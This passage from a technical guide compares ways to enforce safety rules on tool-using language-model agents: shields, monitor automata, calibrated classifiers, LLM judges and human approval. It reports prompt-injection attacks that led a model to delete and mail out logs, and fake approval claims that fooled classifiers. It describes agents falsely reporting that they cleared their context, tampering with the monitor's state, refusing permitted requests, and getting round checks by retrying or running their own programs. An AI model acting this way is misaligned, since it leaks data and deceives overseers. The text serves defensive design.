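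The experiments also show why a shield needs to check arguments. The official scorer for a benchmark on registering hospital patients did not check them. Without a shield, 68% of the Qwen3 runs it counted as successes included a registration whose details didn't match what the agent had just looked up. With MENTOR's advice, none did.

Neither Agent-C nor MENTOR checks what the agent says in ordinary text. If the office agent can talk to someone outside the company, it can also send information through its replies, so the designer must route them through a tool that the shield checks.

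### Which rules blocking can enforce

The monitor for a firm with twenty clients needed 22 live states, and no fixed table would be large enough if the firm could add clients without limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies rules of this kind, where actions carry data such as names and amounts from an unlimited range. The monitor becomes a register automaton, a finite-state machine that can also store a fixed number of data values and compare new values with them.

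One register and three live states are enough for the client rule: no client file read, files from one client read, and files from several read. The register stores the client's name at the first read, and a later read of another client's file moves the automaton to "several". Ray also allows a separate counter for each name, so a monitor can limit the total that an agent transfers to each recipient in a day.

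Ray asks which rules a gate can enforce if it must decide before each action takes effect and can't undo anything. The gate must prevent every violation and leave runs that follow the rule unchanged. A gate built from a register automaton can enforce a rule exactly when every violation occurs at some definite point in the run (Schneider's condition) and a register automaton can recognise the histories that contain no violation yet. If the gate may query outside facts, such as whether a message contains personal data, the result assumes that the answers are always correct.

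Ray gives "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" as an example of a rule that fails Schneider's condition. Requiring a clear after every read has the same form. A gate that must not disturb acceptable runs has to allow the payment, even though the confirmation may never come. Agent-C and MENTOR handle such duties by controlling when the session may end. An agent breaks the rule "the agent may not finish while a payment is unconfirmed" at a definite moment, so a gate can enforce it. This doesn't guarantee a confirmation, because the agent may crash or reach its step limit first. In the Operations tests, MENTOR stopped enforcing unmet duties after 25 calls.

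More expressive rule languages make mistakes harder to find. Ray proves that if a rule may use two counters that can go up, go down, and be tested for zero, no program can always tell whether the rule could ever block anything. Designers can avoid this problem by using counters that only go up, comparing them only with fixed limits, and keeping the counters for different names separate. These restricted counters can still express spending caps and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access".

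When a classifier answers a question such as "does this message contain personal data?", the guarantee becomes statistical. Ray bases the certificate on conformal calibration. The designer collects examples of real violations and sets the classifier's threshold so that it misses few enough of them. If future violations resemble the examples, the expected miss rate stays below the target. ShieldAgent, by Chen, Kang and Li, also works with uncertain judgements, using what Ray describes as probabilistic-logic reasoning about policies.

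Certifying a low miss rate takes many examples of violations. With n known violations, the standard formula can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) unless the gate blocks everything. Ray had 35 violations and used about half of them at a time for calibration, so the lowest certifiable rate was a little over 5%. At a target of 5%, all 23 classifier runs ended up with a threshold that blocked everything. To keep the total risk below 5% over ten steps, divided equally among them, the designer would need a miss rate of 0.5% per step and at least 199 examples.

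An attacker can also make violations look unlike the examples. When Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the classifiers' input, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 classifiers tested. Blocking can also change the agent's later behaviour. When Ray ran 389 tasks with and without one of the gates, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it. Designers can't predict such effects from a classifier's error rate on stored examples, so they have to test the agent with the gate in place.

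### Certificates from logs

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) reduce the transcript to a few true-or-false facts, called predicates, such as whether the agent has permission to write. They then bound the probability that any agent behind the shield reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. They do not model the language model itself.

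The HALT action hands control to a human and must always be available and safe. The original office meets this requirement, but the version with a scheduled message that the agent can't cancel does not.

The method also relies on the Markov assumption, which here means that the predicates and the chosen action contain everything in the transcript that affects the probabilities of the next state. The predicates must therefore include the monitor's state, as they do in the product model.

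The calculation then works as follows:

1. For each combination of state and action, the designer lists the possible next states. Leaving one out invalidates the guarantee.
2. The designer fixes a sample size n for each combination before looking at the logs. The program counts the outcomes in the first n cases, and if there are fewer than n, it treats every distribution over the listed outcomes as possible.
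3. Around each set of estimated probabilities, the program draws a margin of √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)), where k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of combinations with uncertain outcomes, and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. The margin limits the sum of the errors in the k probabilities.
4. Working backwards from the last step, the program assumes the most dangerous permitted action and the most dangerous probabilities within the margin.
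5. If the resulting risk is over the limit, the program forbids more actions and calculates again. It can always succeed by leaving only HALT.

Suppose there are ten uncertain combinations with two outcomes each, and the designer wants 95% confidence from 4,000 cases of each combination. The margin is √((2/4,000) ln 400) ≈ 0.055. Any probability added to one outcome is taken from the other, so each estimate can be off by half the margin, about 2.7 percentage points. If an action never caused harm in 4,000 cases, the certificate can therefore only guarantee that its risk is at most about 2.7%, and that the combined risk of ten such actions is at most about 24%.

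Baheri and Wei tested the method on a small grid with known probabilities. The certified upper bound on risk was 7.2%, and the true worst case was 0.9%. In a simulated file system, they built a shield from 4,000 logged episodes of a careful agent that had never done anything dangerous. A simpler shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk because the logs contained no accidents. Under that shield, an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The robust shield treated unseen actions as possibly harmful and blocked the dangerous ones, while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of state and action.

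They then put language models behind the same shield without recalculating anything. About a quarter of the episodes included a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When always choosing its most likely output, Qwen2.5-7B followed the instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes without the shield. With the shield, no episode ended in harm, and the model completed as many tasks as before. The smaller 3B model improved from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

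A designer can test the Markov assumption by checking whether earlier states help predict the next one once the current state is known. When Baheri and Wei removed the confirmation predicate, 4 of 7 testable combinations failed this test. Passing doesn't prove that the assumption holds, because the test can't detect dependence on unrecorded facts. The designer can also allow for some dependence on history. If the history can shift the next-state probabilities by at most η in total, the certified risk over T steps rises by at most Tη/2, which is 10 percentage points for T = 10 and η = 0.02.

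### When the labeller is wrong

If the labeller misses a confidential read, the monitor stays in "clean" and the shield lets the next send through. Suppose it misses 2% of confidential reads, each independently of the others, and the agent gets ten opportunities to read and then send. If the agent tries each time, the probability that at least one violation gets through is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

After a hundred opportunities it is about 87%. To keep it to 1% over ten opportunities, the labeller could miss only about one read in a thousand.

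Errors are rarely independent. If the labeller fails on scanned documents, it may miss every read in one task and none in another. As with budgets spread over many sessions, the probability of at least one miss in ten reads can then range from 2% to 20%. An attacker who finds a format that the labeller always misses can make a leak certain.

A second labeller helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each labeller misses 2% of reads and the shield acts when either one recognises a read. Ray's bounds for combined classifiers imply that the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. It would be 0.04% if the errors were independent, but for two copies of the same language model it will probably be close to 2%.

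False alarms create extra work for the agent but don't make it less safe. If the labeller mistakes a public search for a confidential read, the agent has to clear its context before sending, and the reward for the run drops from 6 to 1 − 4 + 5 = 2. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the average reward falls only to 5.8. When a leak would be serious, it makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses.

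In MENTOR's tests, the choice of labeller could matter more than the choice of agent. On one set of tasks, Gemma 4 succeeded in all three runs on 79% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but on less than 10% with several smaller, untrained labellers. Without a shield, it succeeded in all five runs on more than a fifth of the same tasks, so a poor labeller was worse than no shield. With a small labeller trained on GPT-4.1's labels, the three-run figure rose to 60%. On a set of retail tasks, the choice of labeller made little difference.

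The safest solution is to label each file read without relying on judgement. Ordinary code can do this if the file server marks every file as confidential or public and the mark stays attached to the text. The company still has to mark its files correctly, but an attacker can't change a mark by rewording a document.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the company tests its shield in 300 independent runs and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is v, a clean record has probability (1 − v)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

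v = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Baheri and Wei report a bound of 2% on the rate of harm for each model or setting, based on 150 episodes each without harm. Pooling all 1,050 episodes lowers the bound to 0.29%, but only for the average across the seven controllers. Attacks were rarer, and 39 attacked episodes without harm bound the rate under attack at only about 7.4%. These episodes give no bound for attacks unlike the one tested.

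Runs in which the agent never comes close to a violation provide little evidence that the shield works. If only 30 of the company's 300 runs include a confidential read followed by an attempt to send, a labeller that misses 2% of reads would pass the whole test with probability 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55. Testers should create such attempts deliberately, count them, and use new ones after each repair.

### Conditions for a real guarantee

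A hard constraint needs an argument based on how the system is built, and no number of clean runs can replace that argument. It holds only if the rules and labels are correct and every effect on the world passes through the shield. An agent that can run its own programs can send a file without calling the mail tool, so the monitor never receives the send event s. The company has to cut off the programs' network access or send their traffic through the same check. It also has to check background jobs and messages to other agents.

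The agent must also be unable to alter the record. If the monitor's state is in a file the agent can edit, the agent can change "has read" to "clean", by accident or because an injected instruction tells it to. The surrounding software should keep the record and clear the context itself, because the agent may report that it has cleared its context when it has not.

Finally, the shield is reliable only if nothing relevant changes between the check and the execution. The shield might approve the upload of a harmless document, and another process might then replace it with the confidential file before the upload starts. Agent-C has the same weakness in the shop if someone changes an order's recorded payment method after the check on a refund. Kamath and colleagues explicitly assume that no other process changes the tools' data. One remedy is to upload the exact bytes the shield checked. For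 a database, the tool can run the check and the refund as a single transaction, which fails if the order has changed.

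## Choosing between the linear program, a shield and other safeguards

Writing the office rule into the agent's instructions and relying on the agent to follow it avoids the work of building a linear program or shield, but tests of this approach give discouraging results, especially when the rule concerns the order of actions.

### How often agents keep to an order they were given

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models followed written customer service procedures in seven domains, with 167 tools and over 900 test cases. Reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best. Other powerful models passed only 30–50% of the cases, and users could easily talk agents into ignoring the procedures.

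*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, had 663 tasks in five domains. For example, an agent renewing vehicle insurance must first verify that the customer has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle currently has insurance. To pass, an agent must carry out every required check before acting, never act while a condition is unmet, and leave the database in the right state. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. On the healthcare tasks, the reasoning model o1 passed 92% and Claude passed 39%. Claude's pass rate on those tasks fell to about 25% when the user tried to persuade it to do something prohibited. Some failures were refusals of permitted requests, so the failure rates overstate how often agents broke a rule.

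Newer models have the same difficulty. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 358 programming tasks whose instructions included requirements such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1% of the individual requirements but met all of them in only 19.0% of the tasks. Its code passed the tests in 43.6% of the tasks, so in at least 24.6% of the tasks the code passed even though the agent had missed a requirement.

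Requirements about order were the hardest to meet among those that combined several others. A breakdown for three of the models shows that they satisfied 58.1% of the requirements of the form "do A and B" but only 46.7% of the form "do A, then B". This gap only roughly measures how much difficulty order adds, because the two groups contain different requirements. The true figure for "then" may be lower, since the language model that graded these items was sometimes lenient about order.

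Compliance also depended on the scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. GPT-5.4 mini passed 58.5% of all checks with one scaffold and 30.8% with another. A company that measures how well its agent follows the office rule would have to measure again after changing the scaffold.

Agents are no better at working out rules that nobody has written down. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on planning tasks for robots without telling them which actions were dangerous. For example, a robot told to put down a knife while a child is nearby should put it in a drawer, not on the table. On 1,044 difficult tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to find a working plan only 0.4% of the time, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. At its highest reasoning effort, 81.4% of GPT-5's working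 plans were safe, compared with 48.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Models that were better at planning were not much better at avoiding danger. Across 18 open-weight models of very different sizes, the share of tasks for which a model produced a working plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share in which it avoided the danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. Models had more trouble avoiding danger when the safe plan needed extra actions, as it does in the office, where r, c, s is one action longer than r, s. The study doesn't measure whether models obey a stated rule, but it suggests that a company can't count on a capable agent to notice a rule the company forgot to write.

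An instruction therefore works like a budget constraint with an unknown limit that nobody chose. It's still worth including, because an agent given the rule will have fewer actions refused.

### Penalties in training

Training can penalize the violation itself. In the office example, the dual price of the rule is 3, so the best plan remains r, s, which is certain to violate the rule, until the penalty reaches 3. Above that, the best plan is p, s, which doesn't violate it.

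That threshold depends on the circumstances. If the public sources go offline, the best permitted plan is r, c, s, worth 5, so the penalty has to exceed 9 − 5 = 4. If the training process detects only half of all violations, a penalty of λ lowers the average value of r, s by only λ/2, so λ has to exceed 6. If both happen, λ has to exceed 8. A designer who had carefully calculated a penalty of 3.5 would get an agent that leaks in all three cases.

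A penalty of 1,000 works in the office because we can solve the problem exactly, but an agent that learns by trial and error may respond to a large penalty by giving up useful behaviour as well. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, wrote forbidden patterns as regular expressions, turned them into automata and penalised the learner when an automaton reached a violation. One pattern was "dithering", in which a joint moves left, right, left, right or the reverse. As they raised the penalty for a simulated running robot, violations per episode fell from 81 to 17 at the largest penalty. The reward rose from about 1,460 to 2,520 and then fell to 640.

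They also tried the automaton as an action mask, which replaced a forbidden move with the agent's next-best choice. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the agent was not allowed to move in the same direction four times in a row, the best penalty reduced violations from 9.7 to 2.7 per 100 steps. The mask reduced them to zero, as it did in every game they tested. With the mask, the score fell clearly in one version of Breakout and changed little in most other cases.

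When Quint and colleagues used the mask during training and then switched it off, many of the violations came back. In Space Invaders, the agent committed 14.6 violations per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 for an agent trained without a mask or penalty. This is probably because the masked agent never faced bad consequences for forbidden moves during training, so it didn't learn to avoid them.

Penalties work better if the learner can see the monitor's state. Quint and colleagues compared learners with and without this information in twelve simulated robot tasks with a limit on expected cost. In six of the tasks, the informed learner did at least as well on both reward and cost, and better on at least one. They also tried spreading the cost out by adding some when the monitor moves closer to a violation and subtracting it when the monitor moves back. In the office example, reading would then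 add a cost immediately, and clearing would subtract it.

For a language model, penalty training can make leaks rarer across ordinary tasks, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular run. The designer also can't calculate the threshold, because they don't know the value the model assigns to each plan.

### Predicting violations

A monitor might estimate the danger from recorded runs and step in early. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts and uses logged runs to estimate how often the agent moves from one such state to another. These estimates form a Markov chain, which is an MDP without a choice of actions, because the probabilities already reflect how the agent tends to act. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that a run will stay safe from the current state. If this is below a threshold, the monitor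 stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

In a test on household tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o mini completed 59.4% of the tasks without a monitor, and 40.6% of its runs were unsafe. Stopping the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but it also reduced completion to 10.4%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 resulted in 21.4% unsafe runs and 41.1% completion. Warning the agent at 0.9 did better than stopping it at 0.5 on both measures, with 14.1% unsafe runs and 47.7% completion, though the agent could ignore the warning.

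The office example shows why the trade-off is so poor for a rule about the agent's own actions. Suppose the agent reads the file in half of its logged runs and, in a fifth of those, then sends without clearing its context. Its chance of staying safe is 0.9 at the start and 0.8 after reading. With a threshold of 0.85, the monitor stops the agent after every read, although in four cases out of five the agent would have cleared its context or stopped. With a threshold of 0.75, the monitor does nothing until the agent has sent the text. No threshold allows the read and blocks only the forbidden send, unless the state includes the action that the agent is about to take. In that case, the monitor automaton can block the same sends without any logs.

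The estimates may also be inaccurate. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task, but they calculate that guaranteeing the household estimates to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. Even that guarantee relies on the Markov assumption, so the recorded facts have to include the monitor's state. An update to the agent, or an attack on it, can also change the behavior that the chain describes.

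Prediction is more useful where the danger builds up outside the agent's control. Wang and colleagues also monitored simulated cars. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor gave warnings up to 16 seconds before a violation and raised no false alarms in their safe test scenarios. It raised false alarms in 75% of those scenarios at a threshold of 0.5, and in all of them at 0.7.

A warning doesn't help if nothing can be done by the time it arrives. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues train a guardrail that both predicts failure and chooses a way out. They assign each state s of the world a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if the state counts as a failure. For a shopping agent, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The safety value of a situation is

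V = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ),

the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does everything it can to stay safe. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. A shield with look-ahead makes the same distinction, but it computes the safe states from a model, while the guardrail learns them by trial and error in a simulator.

In a driving simulation, Pandya and colleagues first let the guardrail steer on its own. It reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller with exact knowledge of the car's position failed in 13.2%, and GPT-4o failed in 68.2%. They then used the guardrail to correct other language models, which worked better than using a monitor that had learned only to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. That monitor hardly helped, even when paired with a good recovery policy, because it flagged the danger too late.

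The guardrail still overestimated how often its recovery policy would work. When the policy would have failed after a proposed action, the guardrail predicted this only 56% of the time. It also needs a realistic simulator, and it must be retrained whenever the definition of failure changes. For the office rule, this work would produce an approximate copy of a table that fits on one line. The method makes more sense for a car, where nobody can list the states.

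### Asking a judge

Some monitors read the whole trajectory, the record of everything the agent has done, and judge whether it adds up to something harmful. This addresses the problem of steps that are harmless alone. SciTrace, a monitor of this type, reportedly detected 78.8% of the cases in which every single call had been approved. That is a large gain over a check that passes all of them, but it is far from a hard constraint. If such a monitor missed the remaining 21.2% at random, an agent that attempted ten violations would succeed at least once with probability

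1 − 0.788¹⁰ ≈ 0.91.

A monitor can prevent a leak only if it runs before each send. One that reads finished logs can only alert the company afterward.

A language model can also judge each proposed call against a policy written in ordinary English, as in Google's semantic governance policies, but its verdict on the same call may vary. Suppose the judge wrongly allows a forbidden send in 5% of checks, independently each time. An agent that retries after every refusal then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting the send through within ten attempts. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because retrying a failed call is normal behaviour. The surrounding software should store each refusal and repeat it until something relevant changes, such as the agent clearing its context.

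Taking the majority of three verdicts would reduce the error from 5% to about 0.7%, but only if the mistakes were independent.

Language-model judges have particular trouble with requirements about order. Zhu and colleagues compared their judge with five experienced engineers, using a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The judge scored 0.86 on requirements that simple rules could check, but 0.69 on requirements about order or priority. About a quarter of the disagreements were about timing, including some where the judge passed an agent that had taken two required actions in the wrong order. In another fifth, the agent said in its report that it would respect a requirement and then didn't, and the judge tended to be more lenient than the engineers. Such a judge might pass an office agent that writes "context cleared" without clearing anything.

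It makes more sense to split the work between a language model judge and the monitor automaton. The judge can detect whether a text contains confidential information, which is hard to express in code, and the automaton can track earlier events. The judge then acts as a labeller, and its mistakes have the same consequences as any other labeller's.

### Human approval

A manager may have information that the automaton lacks, such as that the recipient has signed a confidentiality agreement and can receive the file. If the manager then approves the send, the company gets the full value of 9 instead of 5. Requiring approval changes the rule to "no uncleared sends without permission", which may be what the company originally wanted.

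But a reviewer who sees only the proposed message has the same limitation as a static allowlist. The message may look harmless and not show that the agent has read the file. The approval screen has to show the monitor's state and the source of the text. The approval should apply to that exact text and recipient, so that the agent can't change either afterwards.

A reviewer who has to approve every message will probably stop reading carefully. Suppose the agent sends 200 messages a day and only five of them follow an uncleared read. A monitor can send those five to the reviewer and let the other 195 go out, since they cannot break the rule. This works only if the labeller is reliable, because when it misses a read, the messages that follow go out without review.

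### Proofs before deployment, and cautious agents

Model checking software searches every possible run of a model for a violation before deployment. For a computed policy, it can confirm that the policy never reaches the state "violated". A language model has no table of choices to search, so the checker has to allow for any call at any time. For the office, the checker immediately finds r, s and correctly reports that the agent is unsafe, but this result is not very helpful.

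Verification is most useful when it covers the agent and its shield together. If the combined model has no path to "violated" even when the agent may take any action, the result holds for every language model the company might install. The check can also find design mistakes, such as a second mail tool that bypasses the shield, but only if the model includes that tool. If the designer forgot to include it, the proof will succeed even though the file can still leak.

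Golden Handcuffs is a proposal for making the learning agent itself more careful. The agent allows for the possibility of a loss much larger than any it has experienced, so it treats unfamiliar plans as risky. When it expects poor results, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

Suppose the office agent is used to earning 6 from the plan p, s and assigns a 1% probability to the untried plan r, s causing a loss of L. It then values r, s at 0.99 × 9 − 0.01L, which is less than 6 if L is above 291. With L = 1,000, the agent prefers p, s without being given the office rule, which is an advantage over every method that needs the rule in advance.

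The protection depends on what the agent learns later. If someone else's runs include r, s several times with no visible harm, the agent's estimate of the risk could fall to 0.1%. The plan would then be worth 0.999 × 9 − 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 8, and the agent would choose it. This could easily happen, because a leaked file often causes no harm that the agent can observe. The agent is equally cautious about r, c, s and any other new plan, however harmless.

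### The methods side by side

| Method | What must be known beforehand | Kind of guarantee | Memory of past actions | Effect on reward | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear program | States, transition probabilities, rewards and the rule | Every run or an average, if the agent follows the policy | Monitor state | Best value the rule allows (6 in the office) | The agent departs from the plan |
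| Shield | The rule, the labels and sometimes the possible outcomes | Every run, if every action passes through it | Monitor state | 4 or 5 in the office if the agent ignores it, 6 if the agent plans around it | The labeller misses a read |
| Instructions | The rule in words | None | Whatever the model takes from its context | Small when the agent complies | The agent skips the clear |
| Penalty in training | How much the agent gains from a violation | None for a single run | Only if the learner sees the monitor state | Good at the right size, poor if too large | The penalty is too small or violations go unnoticed |
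| ProbGuard | Logs of the same agent and a definition of "unsafe" | Statistical, with enough logs | Only the facts in the state | Large losses at strict thresholds | It stops every read or acts too late |
| Control-theoretic guardrail | A simulator and a measure of failure | None proven for the learned version | A window of recent text | Better than refusing, because it suggests a way out | It overrates its ability to recover |
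| Trajectory monitor | What harmful sequences look like | A measured detection rate | The whole record | Depends on false alarms | It misses a sequence or reports it afterwards |
| Language-model judge | The policy in words | None | Whatever the prompt contains | Some permitted work is refused | A retry gets a different verdict |
| Human approval | Which calls need review | Depends on the reviewer | What the screen shows | Delay, but exceptions are possible | The reviewer doesn't know about the read |
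| Model checking | A finite model of the whole system | Proof for every run of the model | Monitor state | None by itself | The model leaves out a tool |
| Golden Handcuffs | A trusted mentor and a size for the feared loss | Caution about unfamiliar plans | What the agent has learned so far | Useful new plans are lost | A leak without visible harm starts to look safe |

### A decision procedure

1. **Try to write the rule in symbols that ordinary code can assign.** "No sending after reading a file marked confidential" passes this test. "Never hint at a client's strategy, in any wording" does not, so it needs a statistical method, such as a calibrated classifier or a trajectory monitor. This is the wrong choice if a slightly stricter rule can be written in symbols at an acceptable cost. It is also wrong if the company has only a few dozen examples of violations, or if attackers can try out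 different wordings until one gets through.

2. **Decide whether any run may break the rule.** If none may, and the agent is a language model whose choices nobody can predict, use a shield. Agent-C and MENTOR are existing designs for tool-calling agents. A shield is the wrong choice if the agent has some other way to act on the world, such as running its own programs with network access. It is also wrong if refusing an action can itself cause harm and nobody has a reliable model for looking ahead.

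3. **If some violations are acceptable, or the agent has many ways to do the job, ask whether there is a small model that the company trusts.** If there is, solve the linear program. It finds the best permitted plan, and the dual price shows what the rule costs. It is the wrong choice if the probabilities come from a few logs, if an attacker can change them, or if the monitor has a million states. It is also wrong if nothing makes the agent carry out the plan.

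4. **If the agent keeps running into refusals, use both.** The program supplies a plan that avoids the blocked actions, and the shield covers the cases in which the agent does something else.

The office example shows the benefit of combining the linear program with a shield. Suppose the company computes the plan p, s and gives it to a language-model agent, which follows it in nine runs out of ten and otherwise reads the file and tries to send. Without a shield, the average reward is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3 and a tenth of the runs leak. A budget of 0.1 would give the same figures, but nobody approved that budget. With a shield, an agent that clears after the refusal earns 5 in the remaining runs, so the average is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9 and nothing leaks. With the shield alone, an agent that always reads first would earn 5.

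The combination works poorly if the linear program and the shield enforce different rules. Under a plan computed with a budget of 0.1, the agent reads the file in a tenth of runs in order to send it uncleared. If a hard shield then blocks those sends, the company again gets 5.9, while a plan computed for the hard constraint would have earned 6. The program and the shield should therefore use the same automaton and labels, and when one changes, the other should be recomputed.

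A company can add instructions, judges and warnings to any of these choices. They reduce the number of refusals and may catch a mistake in the labels, but it shouldn't relax a hard constraint because of them.

Sometimes none of the conditions holds, for example when the rule is absolute but can't be written in symbols, or when the agent needs tools that no shield can cover. The remaining option is to remove one of the capabilities that the harm requires. In the office example, the company could remove the agent's access to the confidential file. If the agent needs the file for its job, the company can instead stop it from sending anything outside and have a person send the finished report.
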